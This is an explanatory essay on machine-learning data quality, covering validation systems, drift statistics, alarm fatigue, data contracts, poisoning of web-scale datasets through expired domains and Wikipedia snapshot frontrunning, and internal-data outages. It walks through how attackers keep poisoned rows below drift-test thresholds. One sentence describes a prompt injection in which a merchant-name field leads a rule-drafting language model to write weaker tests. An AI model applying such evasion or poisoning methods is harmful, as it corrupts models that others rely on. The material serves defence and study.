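
Most people who supply data to a company's models mean no harm, and some don't know the models exist. In 2014, Google engineers presented a short workshop paper on the difficulty of maintaining such models. Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create maintenance work later. In the longer version of the paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued that machine-learning systems have all the usual kinds of technical debt and some of their own, many of which come from data.

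A compiler can list the code that a program depends on. Few teams had a similar tool for data, so an engineer could build a model on another team's signal without anyone recording it. Sculley and colleagues call such a signal an unstable data dependency if its behaviour changes over time, either because it comes from a model that keeps learning or because its owners can update it at any time. Even correcting a signal can do harm. Suppose the bank's payments department gives each merchant a risk score that has always been too high, and the fraud classifier has learned to discount it. When the department fixes the score, the classifier still discounts it and misses more fraud. The fraud team could use a frozen copy of the score until it has tested the new version, but the copy grows stale and somebody has to maintain both.

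Producers often can't warn consumers about a change that will harm them, because they don't know who uses their data. Engineers under deadline pressure take whatever signal is convenient, such as one from a log file that another team's model writes. Sculley and colleagues call these engineers *undeclared consumers* and recommend access restrictions and formal service agreements, mainly so that the producer can identify them.

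### Why the failures are silent

A missing file or a number that arrives as text usually crashes the program, and somebody looks into it. But if payment amounts arrive in pence instead of pounds, every row is still a valid number and the classifier still returns an answer.

Retraining makes this worse. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that many models at Meta retrain every few hours or days. Engineers often need longer than that to find and repair a logging fault, so the models learn from the corrupted records. The usual safeguard, testing each new model on records held back from training, doesn't catch the fault because those records come from the same batch and contain it too. Suppose a new release of the Facebook app breaks the sound. The model that ranks the news feed gets worse, then adjusts as it retrains on the broken audio signals. When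 engineers repair the app, the model gets worse again.

It is less clear how often upstream changes are to blame. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the difficulty of running one system across many computers. But outages are the failures people notice, and a pipeline that keeps running on amounts wrongly given in pence might never appear in such a review.

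For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building systems for health care, farming, credit and similar fields. Among them, 92% had experienced at least one *data cascade*, a chain of events in which a data problem causes damage further along, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to surface.

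| Cause | Share of practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a changeable physical world | 54.7% | Weather shifts a roadside camera, and the model stops detecting traffic offences |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicts poaching from records that leave out most of the attacks |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field workers leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
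| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators change a schema without understanding its context, and a robotics team loses four months of medical data |

The changed schema is the closest match to the bank's renamed field, and it belongs to the least common of the four causes. The researchers recruited the 53 participants through professional networks and personal contacts, so the percentages may not represent the industry. Still, the percentages and Google's outages are evidence against the common belief that models break mainly because upstream teams change a unit or a code. Such changes are common, though. Shankar and colleagues say that at Meta, where a model may use tens of thousands of inputs, engineering faults have almost always corrupted some of them.

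### Google's schema, step by step

Google built a system that tests data before models train on it. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, report that hundreds of product teams used it on several petabytes of data a day. It works as follows:

1. The system reads an initial batch and computes summary statistics for each feature (a feature is one input to the model, such as the amount or the merchant's country).
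2. It infers a schema from these statistics. For each feature, the schema gives the type, the share of records that must contain it, the number of values per record and, where it makes sense, a list of permitted values. An engineer reviews the draft and corrects it.
3. The system compares every new batch with the schema and lists the violations.
4. It also compares the distribution of values in each batch with the previous batch, and the training data with the *serving data*, which is what the finished model receives in use.
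5. It alerts an engineer, who either repairs the data or, if the change is legitimate, updates the schema.

Inferring the schema saves a lot of typing, but the rules will include any errors from the first batch. If the payments department's test system was already writing a made-up currency code into the feed that week, the draft schema will permit it unless the engineer spots it. Step 5 also depends on a person's judgement. The system can report that a currency is new, but somebody has to find out whether the bank has started business in another country. Engineers can mark a feature as experimental or in production, so that they don't have to treat every anomaly as equally urgent.

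Step 4 compares training data with serving data to detect *training-serving skew*, a difference between the records a model learned from and the records it receives in use. Skew typically arises when one program prepares the training data and another prepares the live data. One Google team had a model that decided when to ask app users for feedback. One of its text features was in lower case in the live data but had capitals inside the words in the training data. The model treated these as different values, so it had learned nothing about the ones in the live data. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model measurably improved. The same checks found that one feature contained unexpected text in a large share of the training examples, and that the live data had more features than the training data. While another team was moving between platforms, validation showed that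 many training records lacked features, which led the team to a bug in the program that generated the data.

Both faults could occur without an upstream change on a particular day. Comparing this week's training file with last week's would have missed the capital letters, because both files contained them.

### Unit tests for data

*Deequ*, by Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, describes an open-source library from Amazon that applies unit testing to data. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code and checks the result against what the programmer expects. With the library, engineers write down what they assume about a dataset, and the library turns those assumptions into queries and runs them on datasets of up to billions of rows. If a test fails, the pipeline can stop, set the data aside and notify somebody.

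In their worked example, a model predicts which film trailers people will click on. The test checks that every record has a genre, that every genre also occurred in the training data, and that each trailer lasts between 30 and 300 seconds. If somebody switches the duration column to milliseconds, a two-minute trailer becomes 120,000 and fails. A zero, which many programming languages fill in by default when a value is missing, also fails. A cap on counts is just as easy to write and would stop a file that suddenly doubles in size, as a feature file at the network company Cloudflare did in November 2025.

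The trailer check works well because trailers have similar lengths, so the permitted ranges in seconds and in milliseconds do not overlap. Payment amounts vary far more. If the fraud team permits amounts from £0.01 to £10,000, a switch to pence turns a £40 purchase into 4,000, which passes, and only payments above £100 fail. A fixed range check may therefore flag only a few rows when every row is wrong.

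An engineer has to think of each of these rules and keep it up to date. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, tried to reduce this work by having the software suggest rules and look for anomalies in a dataset's past quality measurements. Amazon's system differs from Google's in emphasis. Google's starts with a draft from the data, which the engineer corrects, while Amazon's starts with the engineer's expectations and adds suggestions.

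Language models can now draft such rules too, using field names and documentation as well as a statistical profile. A model can infer, for example, that a column called "amount_gbp" should hold pounds and that a refund should not exceed the original payment. Engineers then approve rules instead of writing them, but an engineer given a thousand plausible rules will probably read few of them carefully. If the model also sees sample rows, a hostile producer could put an instruction in a merchant-name field that leads the model to write a weaker test. The rules should at least be ordinary code that a person can read and that stays fixed until someone approves a change, because a team that has a language model judge each batch afresh has no stable test.

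### Measuring drift

To say that a distribution has changed, a consumer needs to measure the size of the change. For categories, the simplest measure is the largest change in any category's frequency. Suppose last week 80% of payments were in pounds, 15% in euros and 5% in dollars, and this week the shares are 77%, 15% and 8%. The largest change is 0.03, or three percentage points. Google's system lets engineers set a limit on this measure for each feature, and they can judge whether a shift of that size matters without using statistics.

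The *population stability index*, which is popular in credit scoring, adds up a term for every category:

sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

In the example, pounds contribute about 0.001, euros nothing and dollars 0.014, so the total is 0.015. By convention, credit analysts treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift. Pounds and dollars changed by the same three percentage points, but dollars contribute twelve times as much because they were rarer at the start. A category that disappears makes the index infinite, so software usually adds a small amount to every share before calculating the index.

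For numbers such as payment amounts, many teams use the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*. For any amount x, let F(x) be the share of last week's payments that were at most x, and G(x) the same share this week. The test looks for the x at which the two shares are furthest apart:

D = largest value of |F(x) − G(x)|

If 41.0% of payments were at most £20 last week and 41.2% are this week, and no other amount shows a bigger gap, then D is 0.002. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two weeks differed only by chance. For two large samples of n records each, the p-value is approximately 2e^(−nD²).

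With a million records in each sample and a gap of 0.002, nD² is 4 and the p-value is about 0.04. That is significant at the usual 5% level but not at 1%, which requires a gap of 0.0023. With only 1,000 records in each sample, the gap would have to reach 0.06 to be significant even at 5%. The test checks whether anything changed at all. In a million payments something almost always has, but a shift of a fifth of a percentage point will not hurt the classifier.

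Smaller samples have the opposite problem. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered test images from the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how often various tests noticed. The best method needed no new model. It ran the old and the new images through the classifier already in use, and applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of the classifier's outputs. These are its detection rates, averaged over experiments in which 10%, 50% or all of the images were affected:

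| Change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Moderate rotation, shifting and zooming | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Removal of images from one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Faint noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

The removal of a class matters most to a bank, because it is like a vendor no longer sending examples of one type of fraud. The test usually missed it with 1,000 images. Changes that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect. The test caught them 54% of the time with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000, averaged over the types of change.

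Detecting a change doesn't show whether it does damage. Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests on the original MNIST data, which its creators had supposedly split at random, and found a real difference between the training and test images (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this difference was harmless.

They therefore suggest that the team train a second classifier to tell old records from new ones, then have someone label the records it most confidently calls new. If the original model gets those wrong, the shift is harmful. This took one label for every 100 to 1,000 records, which the fraud team could probably manage. But fraud investigators may need weeks to label a disputed payment, and by then the team will have retrained the original model several times.

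### Too many alarms

A team that tests 1,000 features every day at the 1% level should expect about ten alarms a day even if nothing has changed. If one feature really breaks each week, the engineer on duty reads about 70 false alarms for every real one. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so here a feature would trigger an alarm only if its p-value were 0.00001 or lower. False alarms would then occur on at most about one day in a hundred.

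The correction removes only the alarms that come from chance. With a million records on each side, a gap of 0.0035 still meets the stricter level, so small but real changes in customers' behaviour keep triggering alarms. A team with this much data would do better to set limits on the size of the change than to tighten the p-value further.

Meta had already installed schema checks and hand-written constraints like those of Google and Amazon, but Shankar and colleagues report that these did not catch the failures precisely enough. Another alert notified the on-call engineer whenever the share of filled-in values in a feature fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Some got better results by tuning the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method. Much of the work is manual elsewhere too. The engineers interviewed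 for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) described on-call rotations and hand-written rules.

Shankar and colleagues also explain why the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is poorly suited to this job. Suppose 1% of the rows in a batch are wild outliers and the rest are normal. The model's performance may barely drop. The gap D can't exceed 0.01, but with a million rows a gap that size is overwhelming evidence of a change. They got better results with measures that add up the whole area between the two curves instead of taking the widest gap, but these were too slow for their largest datasets, which had hundreds of thousands of columns.

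Their own system, GATE, groups features that normally move together, such as records of whether somebody watched a video for one, two or five seconds, so that one fault does not set off dozens of alarms. For each feature, it computes six statistics, including the average and the share of filled-in values, and measures how far each is from its recent level. It then averages these distances within each group and compares the day's averages with those of the most similar earlier days. A quiet Saturday can therefore match other Saturdays, whereas a simple comparison with Friday would raise an alarm.

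They measured *precision*, the share of alarms that were real, with the threshold set so that the system caught 90% of real failures. A real failure was a day on which a model's performance dropped by a set amount. On two datasets from Instagram, each with more than 20,000 features, precision was 2.9 times and 1.3 times that of an earlier method, or 2.1 times on average. The gain was smaller on the dataset where something failed on roughly half the days, because even a crude alarm was often right.

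Those ratios are encouraging, but the test was small. Each dataset covered about a month in the summer of 2022, and the first contained only about five bad days by the strictest definition of failure. GATE also needs at least a week of history before its alarms are much use. In one case it clearly helped the engineers. A model with more than 10,000 features had been performing badly for several days, and nobody could find the cause because most of the features looked odd in some respect. The group that GATE ranked as most anomalous was full of audio features, which pointed to a fault with the sound.

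### Who should check

All these tests run on the consumer's side, after the producer has made the change. Many data engineers would rather prevent the change with a *data contract*, a written agreement in which the producer promises certain fields, units, meanings and delivery times, and notice before any of them changes. The producer's software then tests each release against the contract. Sculley and colleagues made a similar request in 2015, asking that upstream teams meet service targets that account for the machine-learning system's needs and that any upstream alert reach that system automatically.

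The main argument for testing data at the producer's end is that the producer knows about changes first and can stop them before release. Only the payments department knows on Thursday that amounts will be in pence from Monday. A test there can block the release, while the fraud team can at best reject the file and go without a week of data. One check by the producer also protects every consumer, including those that would never have written a test.

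But the producer doesn't know what matters to each model. Shankar and colleagues note that a model often tolerates a broken feature if it was unimportant, and that the tolerance differs between pipelines. If a department had to block every release that might disrupt some consumer, it would soon stop releasing anything. It also can't make promises to undeclared consumers.

Producers also need a reason to keep data quality high. Sambasivan and colleagues spoke to the founder of a health-care start-up in India who had asked a community health worker why the quality of the data had declined. The worker earned 3,000 rupees a month whether the data was good or bad, and had once done the job well without getting a rise. A contract would not have given the worker a reason to do better. When another Indian health-care team showed its field partners live indicators of data quality, the data improved.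 The teams with the fewest cascades worked closely with the people who collected the data, documented it clearly and monitored what came in.

The bank should ask its payments department for a contract, and can write one into its agreement with the vendor. It can't get one from the merchants whose websites its assistant reads. The fraud team would still have to test incoming files, because a producer may not keep to its contract. With a contract, the team can send back a file that fails and cite the term the producer broke, instead of arguing about what the column was supposed to mean.

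### An attacker who matches the distribution

Tests for accidental errors can be simple because a careless producer isn't trying to pass them. But an attacker may know the test, and some have got past outlier detectors by choosing only records the detectors would accept.

A small attack can pass drift tests even if the attacker does nothing to hide it. An attacker who controls k rows in a batch of a million can change the share of payments below any given amount by at most k divided by a million. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a gap at the 5% level only when it reaches about 0.0019, so fewer than 1,900 rows will not trigger it on their own. The 250 documents that may be enough to poison a language model would produce a gap about an eighth of that size. A limit of 0.01 on the largest difference in category frequency, which would be sensible for catching accidents, allows 10,000 rows.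 When engineers loosen a limit because it triggers too often, they also increase the number of rows an attacker can change undetected.

A larger attack can escape every test that examines one column at a time. Suppose a corrupt investigator marks 500 fraudulent payments as legitimate and 500 legitimate ones as fraud. The share of payments labelled "fraud" stays the same and the other columns don't change, so each test reports a difference of zero.

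The trace is in the combination of columns. If most of the 500 cleared payments went to one merchant, that merchant's fraud rate will have fallen. The team can test for this, but ten fields make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and each of these splits into many categories, most with too few payments to show anything. Each additional test also adds false alarms. Methods that compress many columns into a few numbers can also miss changes, because different records can compress to the same result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct a shift that such a test can't detect. They thought this very unlikely to happen by accident, and said their approach was not a defence against worst-case attacks.

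Patient attackers, like those who retrain the detectors in industrial plants, can also get past drift tests. Most of these tests compare a batch with the previous one, or with an average of recent ones, because fixed limits go out of date. If the limit is one percentage point a week, an attacker who moves a category by 0.9 points each week will have moved it nine points after ten weeks without raising an alarm, because each poisoned batch becomes the standard for the next. The fraud team could also compare every batch with a carefully examined one from last January, but by December its honest customers will have changed their habits too, and that comparison will raise an alarm whether or not anyone is attacking.

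## Web datasets that change after they are checked, 2021 to 2024

The bank's fraud team receives its data as files, which it can copy, test and keep. The large image datasets that appeared from 2021 contain the web addresses of images, not the images themselves. LAION-400M, which the non-profit organisation LAION published that year, lists about 400 million images, and LAION-5B, from 2022, lists more than 5 billion. Each row gives an image's address and the text that went with it on its page, here called the caption. Anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the original websites, perhaps years after LAION checked them.

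### Why publishers use lists and snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) write in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that storing the pictures costs too much and that passing them on can infringe privacy or copyright. The pictures in LAION-5B come to several hundred terabytes. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, LAION downloaded the pictures to compare them with their captions and then discarded them. Users can rebuild the collection with img2dataset, a free program that fetches every picture on a list. According to the program's PyPI page, *img2dataset*, ten machines took seven days to download 5.8 billion images, which filled 240 terabytes.

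Distributing a list of links also shifts responsibility to the websites that host the images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who found their own medical records among the LAION-5B images and asked for their removal. A LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". A list does help such people in one way. Once a website takes a picture down, nobody who later uses the list to download the images will get it, whereas an archive would go on distributing it. However, the website can also replace the picture with a different one.

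Text takes up much less space, so publishers of text datasets usually distribute the text itself. Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling its live pages and instead offers a *snapshot*, a complete copy, twice a month. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web, also publishes its archives regularly. Many models are trained on these copies. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model, and all the text in the popular WikiText dataset.

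People who download a list of image links rely on millions of websites to return the same pictures the curators saw. A Wikipedia snapshot gives everyone the same bytes, but its users rely on volunteers to have removed any vandalism before the copy was complete. Earlier research on poisoning had mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied how much harm this would cause. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider with little money could get anything into these datasets, and found a way to do so for both kinds.

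### Domains that change owner

The holder of a web domain pays a yearly fee, and if the payments stop, anyone else can register the name. Suppose a public list contains the addresses and captions of 500 cake photographs on a bakery's website. If the bakery closes and its domain lapses, the list still contains those addresses and captions, but whoever registers the domain next decides which pictures the addresses return.

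Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the curator and the later downloader see different content at the same address. It is the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw again, with an interval of years instead of half an hour. The new owner doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download from then on is affected. However, the new owner can't change the captions or add addresses to the list. Criminals had already used expired domains to spread malware and take over email accounts.

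To find out how much of each dataset was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain from two data centres and counted it as expired only if all the lookups failed. They counted it as buyable only if a registrar also offered it at an ordinary price, which excluded names that speculators were holding. Then they worked out how many images $1,000 would buy, starting with the domains that offered the most images per dollar. These are the shares for 2023:

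| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
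| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The three LAION datasets from 2022 are the parts of LAION-5B. Older datasets are generally easier to poison by buying domains because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, while the study was under way, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. Collecting it had taken almost a year, and some websites disappeared in that time.

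These small percentages can be enough for an attack, because earlier attacks on models of this kind often needed only 0.01% of the data. Controlling that share of LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that share is about 40,000 pictures, so each cost roughly 0.15 cents a year.

### Who still downloads the lists

An attacker who buys an expired domain can only affect people who have yet to download the dataset. To see whether people were still downloading, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests to them for twelve months from August 2022. They returned an error to every request, so the downloaders skipped those pictures.

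The purchased domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other crawlers. To count as a download of the dataset, a single internet address had to request at least 90% of the listed pictures on those domains, including some from all six, and at least half its requests to the domains had to be for pictures on the list. For Conceptual Captions 3M, 64 of 2,401 internet addresses a month met these conditions. The requests also arrived in the same random order as the lists, which a crawler that found the pictures in some other way would be very unlikely to reproduce.

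Conceptual Captions 3M, by then four years old, still had at least 29 downloads a month, and PubFig, from 2010, had at least 15. Across the datasets, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The billion-image lists had only two to seven downloads a month, because most people download a smaller subset that someone else has made. The counting rules miss many of those partial downloads.

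### A thousand images out of 400 million

The researchers trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M to show that a buyer of domains could do harm. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and people use them to classify and filter images and as components of image generators. Earlier attacks had worked on 3 million images, and the attacker could also write the captions. This attack had to work on more than a hundred times as many images, with captions written by other people.

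The researchers chose ten pictures and a wrong label for the model to learn for each. For each label, they found 1,000 rows whose captions already contained it and whose pictures were on cheap expired domains. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced those pictures with the chosen one. The model trained on this copy gave the wrong label to six of the ten pictures. They also tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses a CLIP model, block ten harmless pictures as obscene, and succeeded with nine.

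A thousand images are 0.00025% of the dataset, one fortieth of the share that $60 buys. This comparison makes the attack look easier than it is, because only rows with suitable captions are useful to the attacker. The sample was small, with ten targets of each kind in a single trained model. But the attacks succeeded often enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, and the model learned from all 20 sets of poison at once, so the attacks did not stop one another from working.

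### Looking for real attacks

For years, anyone could have bought a lapsed domain listed in one of these datasets and changed the images it served, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had. They searched for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now returned different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, where they had the original files, they examined every domain with more than ten images. When they compared images by similarity, they found only one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. Comparing exact hashes found two more, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had briefly let the registrations lapse and had re-encoded the images.

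LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had kept the original files. The researchers had only the numerical summaries that LAION had computed with a CLIP model. Based on these, 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The researchers looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that seemed malicious.

The result for Conceptual Captions is good evidence that nobody had bought domains on a large scale to poison it. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker because more than 4 million domains had at least one changed picture, so a sample of a few thousand could easily miss a handful of poisoned ones. A careful attacker could also have made pictures whose summaries stayed close to those of the originals.

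### Edits that outlive their correction

Buying a domain gives an attacker lasting control of a page, whereas anyone can edit Wikipedia but volunteers often undo malicious edits within minutes. If a malicious edit is live when Wikipedia copies the article for a snapshot, though, it stays in that snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the page. At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order, on fixed dates and at a steady pace, and documented the procedure publicly, so an attacker could predict roughly when each article would be copied. Carlini and colleagues call editing an article just before it is copied *frontrunning*, after traders who act just ahead of an order they know is coming.

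The researchers made no malicious edits, which would have harmed Wikipedia, and instead estimated the danger from public records. An edit misses the snapshot if it is made after the page is copied, or if someone undoes it before then. In most cases, the researchers could predict the time of copying to within about half an hour. In 18 months of English Wikipedia's edit history, about 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the edit they undid. From these figures, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

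That is far below 32% because they settled every uncertainty against the attacker. They knew only the interval in which each article was copied, so they treated an edit as too late if it came after the interval began, and assumed that volunteers had until the interval ended to undo it. They also allowed only one attempt per article. An attacker who kept trying with a few chosen articles would do better, and the estimate leaves out malicious edits that nobody noticed.

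In other respects the estimate favours the attacker. It leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast one account can edit and its bans on abusive IP addresses. The researchers also chose the best timing using the same data on which they measured success, though they expected a real attacker to come close by studying more snapshots. They thought it unlikely that anyone would poison shares as large as these. The 6.5% is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds, about one in fifteen. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into one snapshot would take about 3,850 malicious edits within a day, which volunteers would probably notice. In 2025 the NSA wrote that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, without mentioning these conditions.

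The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of the 35, an edit was more likely to get through than in English. Small Wikipedias take less time to copy, and that time varies less between snapshots, so the timing is easier to predict. Datasets in languages other than English also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available. The figures for individual languages are rough, because the researchers identified corrections by searching edit comments for words such as "revert", and none of them worked on those Wikipedias. For very small Wikipedias where edits are rare, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, the method gives only a very low minimum.

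### What an exact check throws away

A simple defense against split-view poisoning is to check the integrity of every picture. The curator publishes a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, beside each address, and the downloader discards any picture that doesn't match. Someone who later buys the domain hosting a picture then can't substitute a different one.

Unfortunately, websites change their pictures all the time for ordinary reasons. They resize them, crop them, add a watermark or save them in a more compact format, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and fetched the same addresses again in 2023:

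- Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online.
- Of those, 1.1 million matched their original hash.
- The other 1.8 million did not.

A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the pictures that are still available and leave a third of the original dataset. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 0.08% of the list, or some 2,600 pictures. For each such picture, the check would discard almost 700. Some of these are no loss, such as advertisements or notices that an image has moved, but many are good photographs that have been resized.

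A less strict check might use a *perceptual hash*, which changes little when a picture changes little. COYO-700M came with hashes of this type. They can match a resized photograph to the original, but researchers have repeatedly altered one picture until its perceptual hash matched that of another, and an attacker could do the same with a poisoned picture. An exact hash avoids this problem because it accepts only one file.

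A consumer could also discard a changed picture only if its domain has changed owner as well. Carlini and colleagues used that combination to look for past attacks, and it flagged almost nothing in Conceptual Captions, so filtering this way would discard very little data. But it would miss an intruder who breaks into a website without buying it, or an owner who turns hostile. It would also require looking up the ownership of millions of domains, including 5.6 million for LAION-400M alone.

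The protection a hash gives also depends on when the curator computed it. LAION added its hashes in March 2023, after publishing the lists and discarding the images it had collected. If somebody had replaced an image before LAION obtained the copy it hashed, the replacement would have a valid hash.

### Making snapshots harder to predict

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over a longer period. Malicious edits on English Wikipedia last 2.5 hours on average before somebody undoes them. If the copying takes 24 hours, a maliciously edited article has a 2.5/24 chance, or a little over 10%, of being copied before the edit is undone. They calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles. The figure assumes that the attacker makes the edit only once. An attacker with many accounts could keep the edit in place much longer by restoring it every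 time a volunteer removes it.

Their other proposal is for Wikipedia to hold back each snapshot for a period, such as a day, and apply to it any corrections that trusted moderators make to the live pages in that time. Moderators undo about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's wait would reduce the vandalism in the snapshot by a factor of five. Only trusted moderators' corrections should be applied, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Users would get their data a day later, which hardly matters for a snapshot released twice a month.

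Both measures work only against edits that somebody eventually notices. They would help least on Wikipedias with few moderators, which are often the easiest to frontrun. Neither would stop changes that look fine to human readers but affect what a model learns.

### Who adopted the checks

The researchers contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets and told Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, about frontrunning, which it acknowledged. Maintainers added SHA-256 hashes of the images to six datasets, namely the two Conceptual datasets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but few people used them. Only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked the hashes, and for PubFig the user had to run the check separately. The researchers also gave img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests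 to their domains, an option to check hashes.

Three more datasets then came out without hashes (the 2023 entries in the table above). Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so exposes no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked these checks. They compared the problem to SQL injection, which has a complete and well-known fix that programmers often fail to apply. They also conceded that curators had a reason to hesitate. LAION made the hashes optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

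In December 2023 a researcher at Stanford reported links in LAION-5B to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of such images. LAION (2024) compared those lists with the hashes it had already computed because of the poisoning study, and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open an image. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs.

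LAION adds that the hashes keep previously unknown images out of any training set built from the list, but this is true only for users who check them. In October 2026, according to PyPI, the usual tool, img2dataset, still computed and stored a SHA-256 hash of every picture by default, but compared it with the published hash only if the user turned that option on. The documentation recommends the option to anyone who wants "to be extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Its example is MD5, an older algorithm that LAION also used. Researchers can produce two different files with the same MD5 hash, so the owner of a website could prepare both before the curator's visit and swap them afterwards. This doesn't help somebody who buys a domain later, because they have to match a hash already on the list.

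Publishers have continued to release datasets as lists. DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, has 12.8 billion rows, each including an address, a caption and a hash of the image, and draws on copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. Hong and colleagues report that users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times by 2025, including half a million times in October 2024. These figures count downloads of the lists and don't show how many people then fetched the images or compared the hashes.

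Official advice now follows the 2023 proposals. In May 2025 the NSA and its partner agencies recommended hashing every item, checking items at download and discarding any that fail, and using random or delayed snapshots. They also asked curators to download their data again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. For LAION-5B, each round would take another week of downloading on ten machines, and curators would then have to decide what to do with possibly hundreds of millions of altered pictures.

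These defences don't help much with a general crawl of the web, because there is no checked original to hash, no moderators review the pages, and an honest page may change completely from one month to the next. Strangers can even add text to pages they don't own, such as in comments. Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. The NSA recommends the same, and advises organisations that lack the resources to examine web-crawled data properly not to use it until there is some infrastructure for establishing trust. This rule would also remove most of what makes the web worth crawling, since a photograph on a small bakery's website, for example, usually appears nowhere else.

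## Outages caused by unchecked internal data, 2024 and 2025

Companies run their software on data that their own systems produce, and they often check it less than data from outside. Between July 2024 and November 2025, such internal data led to worldwide outages at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare. In each case, an internal system produced a faulty file or record, the company's network copied it everywhere within minutes, and the program that read it crashed. None of the companies found an attacker behind its outage, and each published a detailed account of what went wrong.

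### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel of customers' Windows computers, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. The program, called the sensor, compares events on the computer with rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike tests each version of the sensor's code at length and submits it to Microsoft for certification. Between sensor releases, it sends out new rules as data files so that it can respond quickly to new attacks.

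CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when the company introduced a new type of rule. A definitions file stated that these rules could use 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every early rule and all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub*, the rules the company sent out in April worked as expected.

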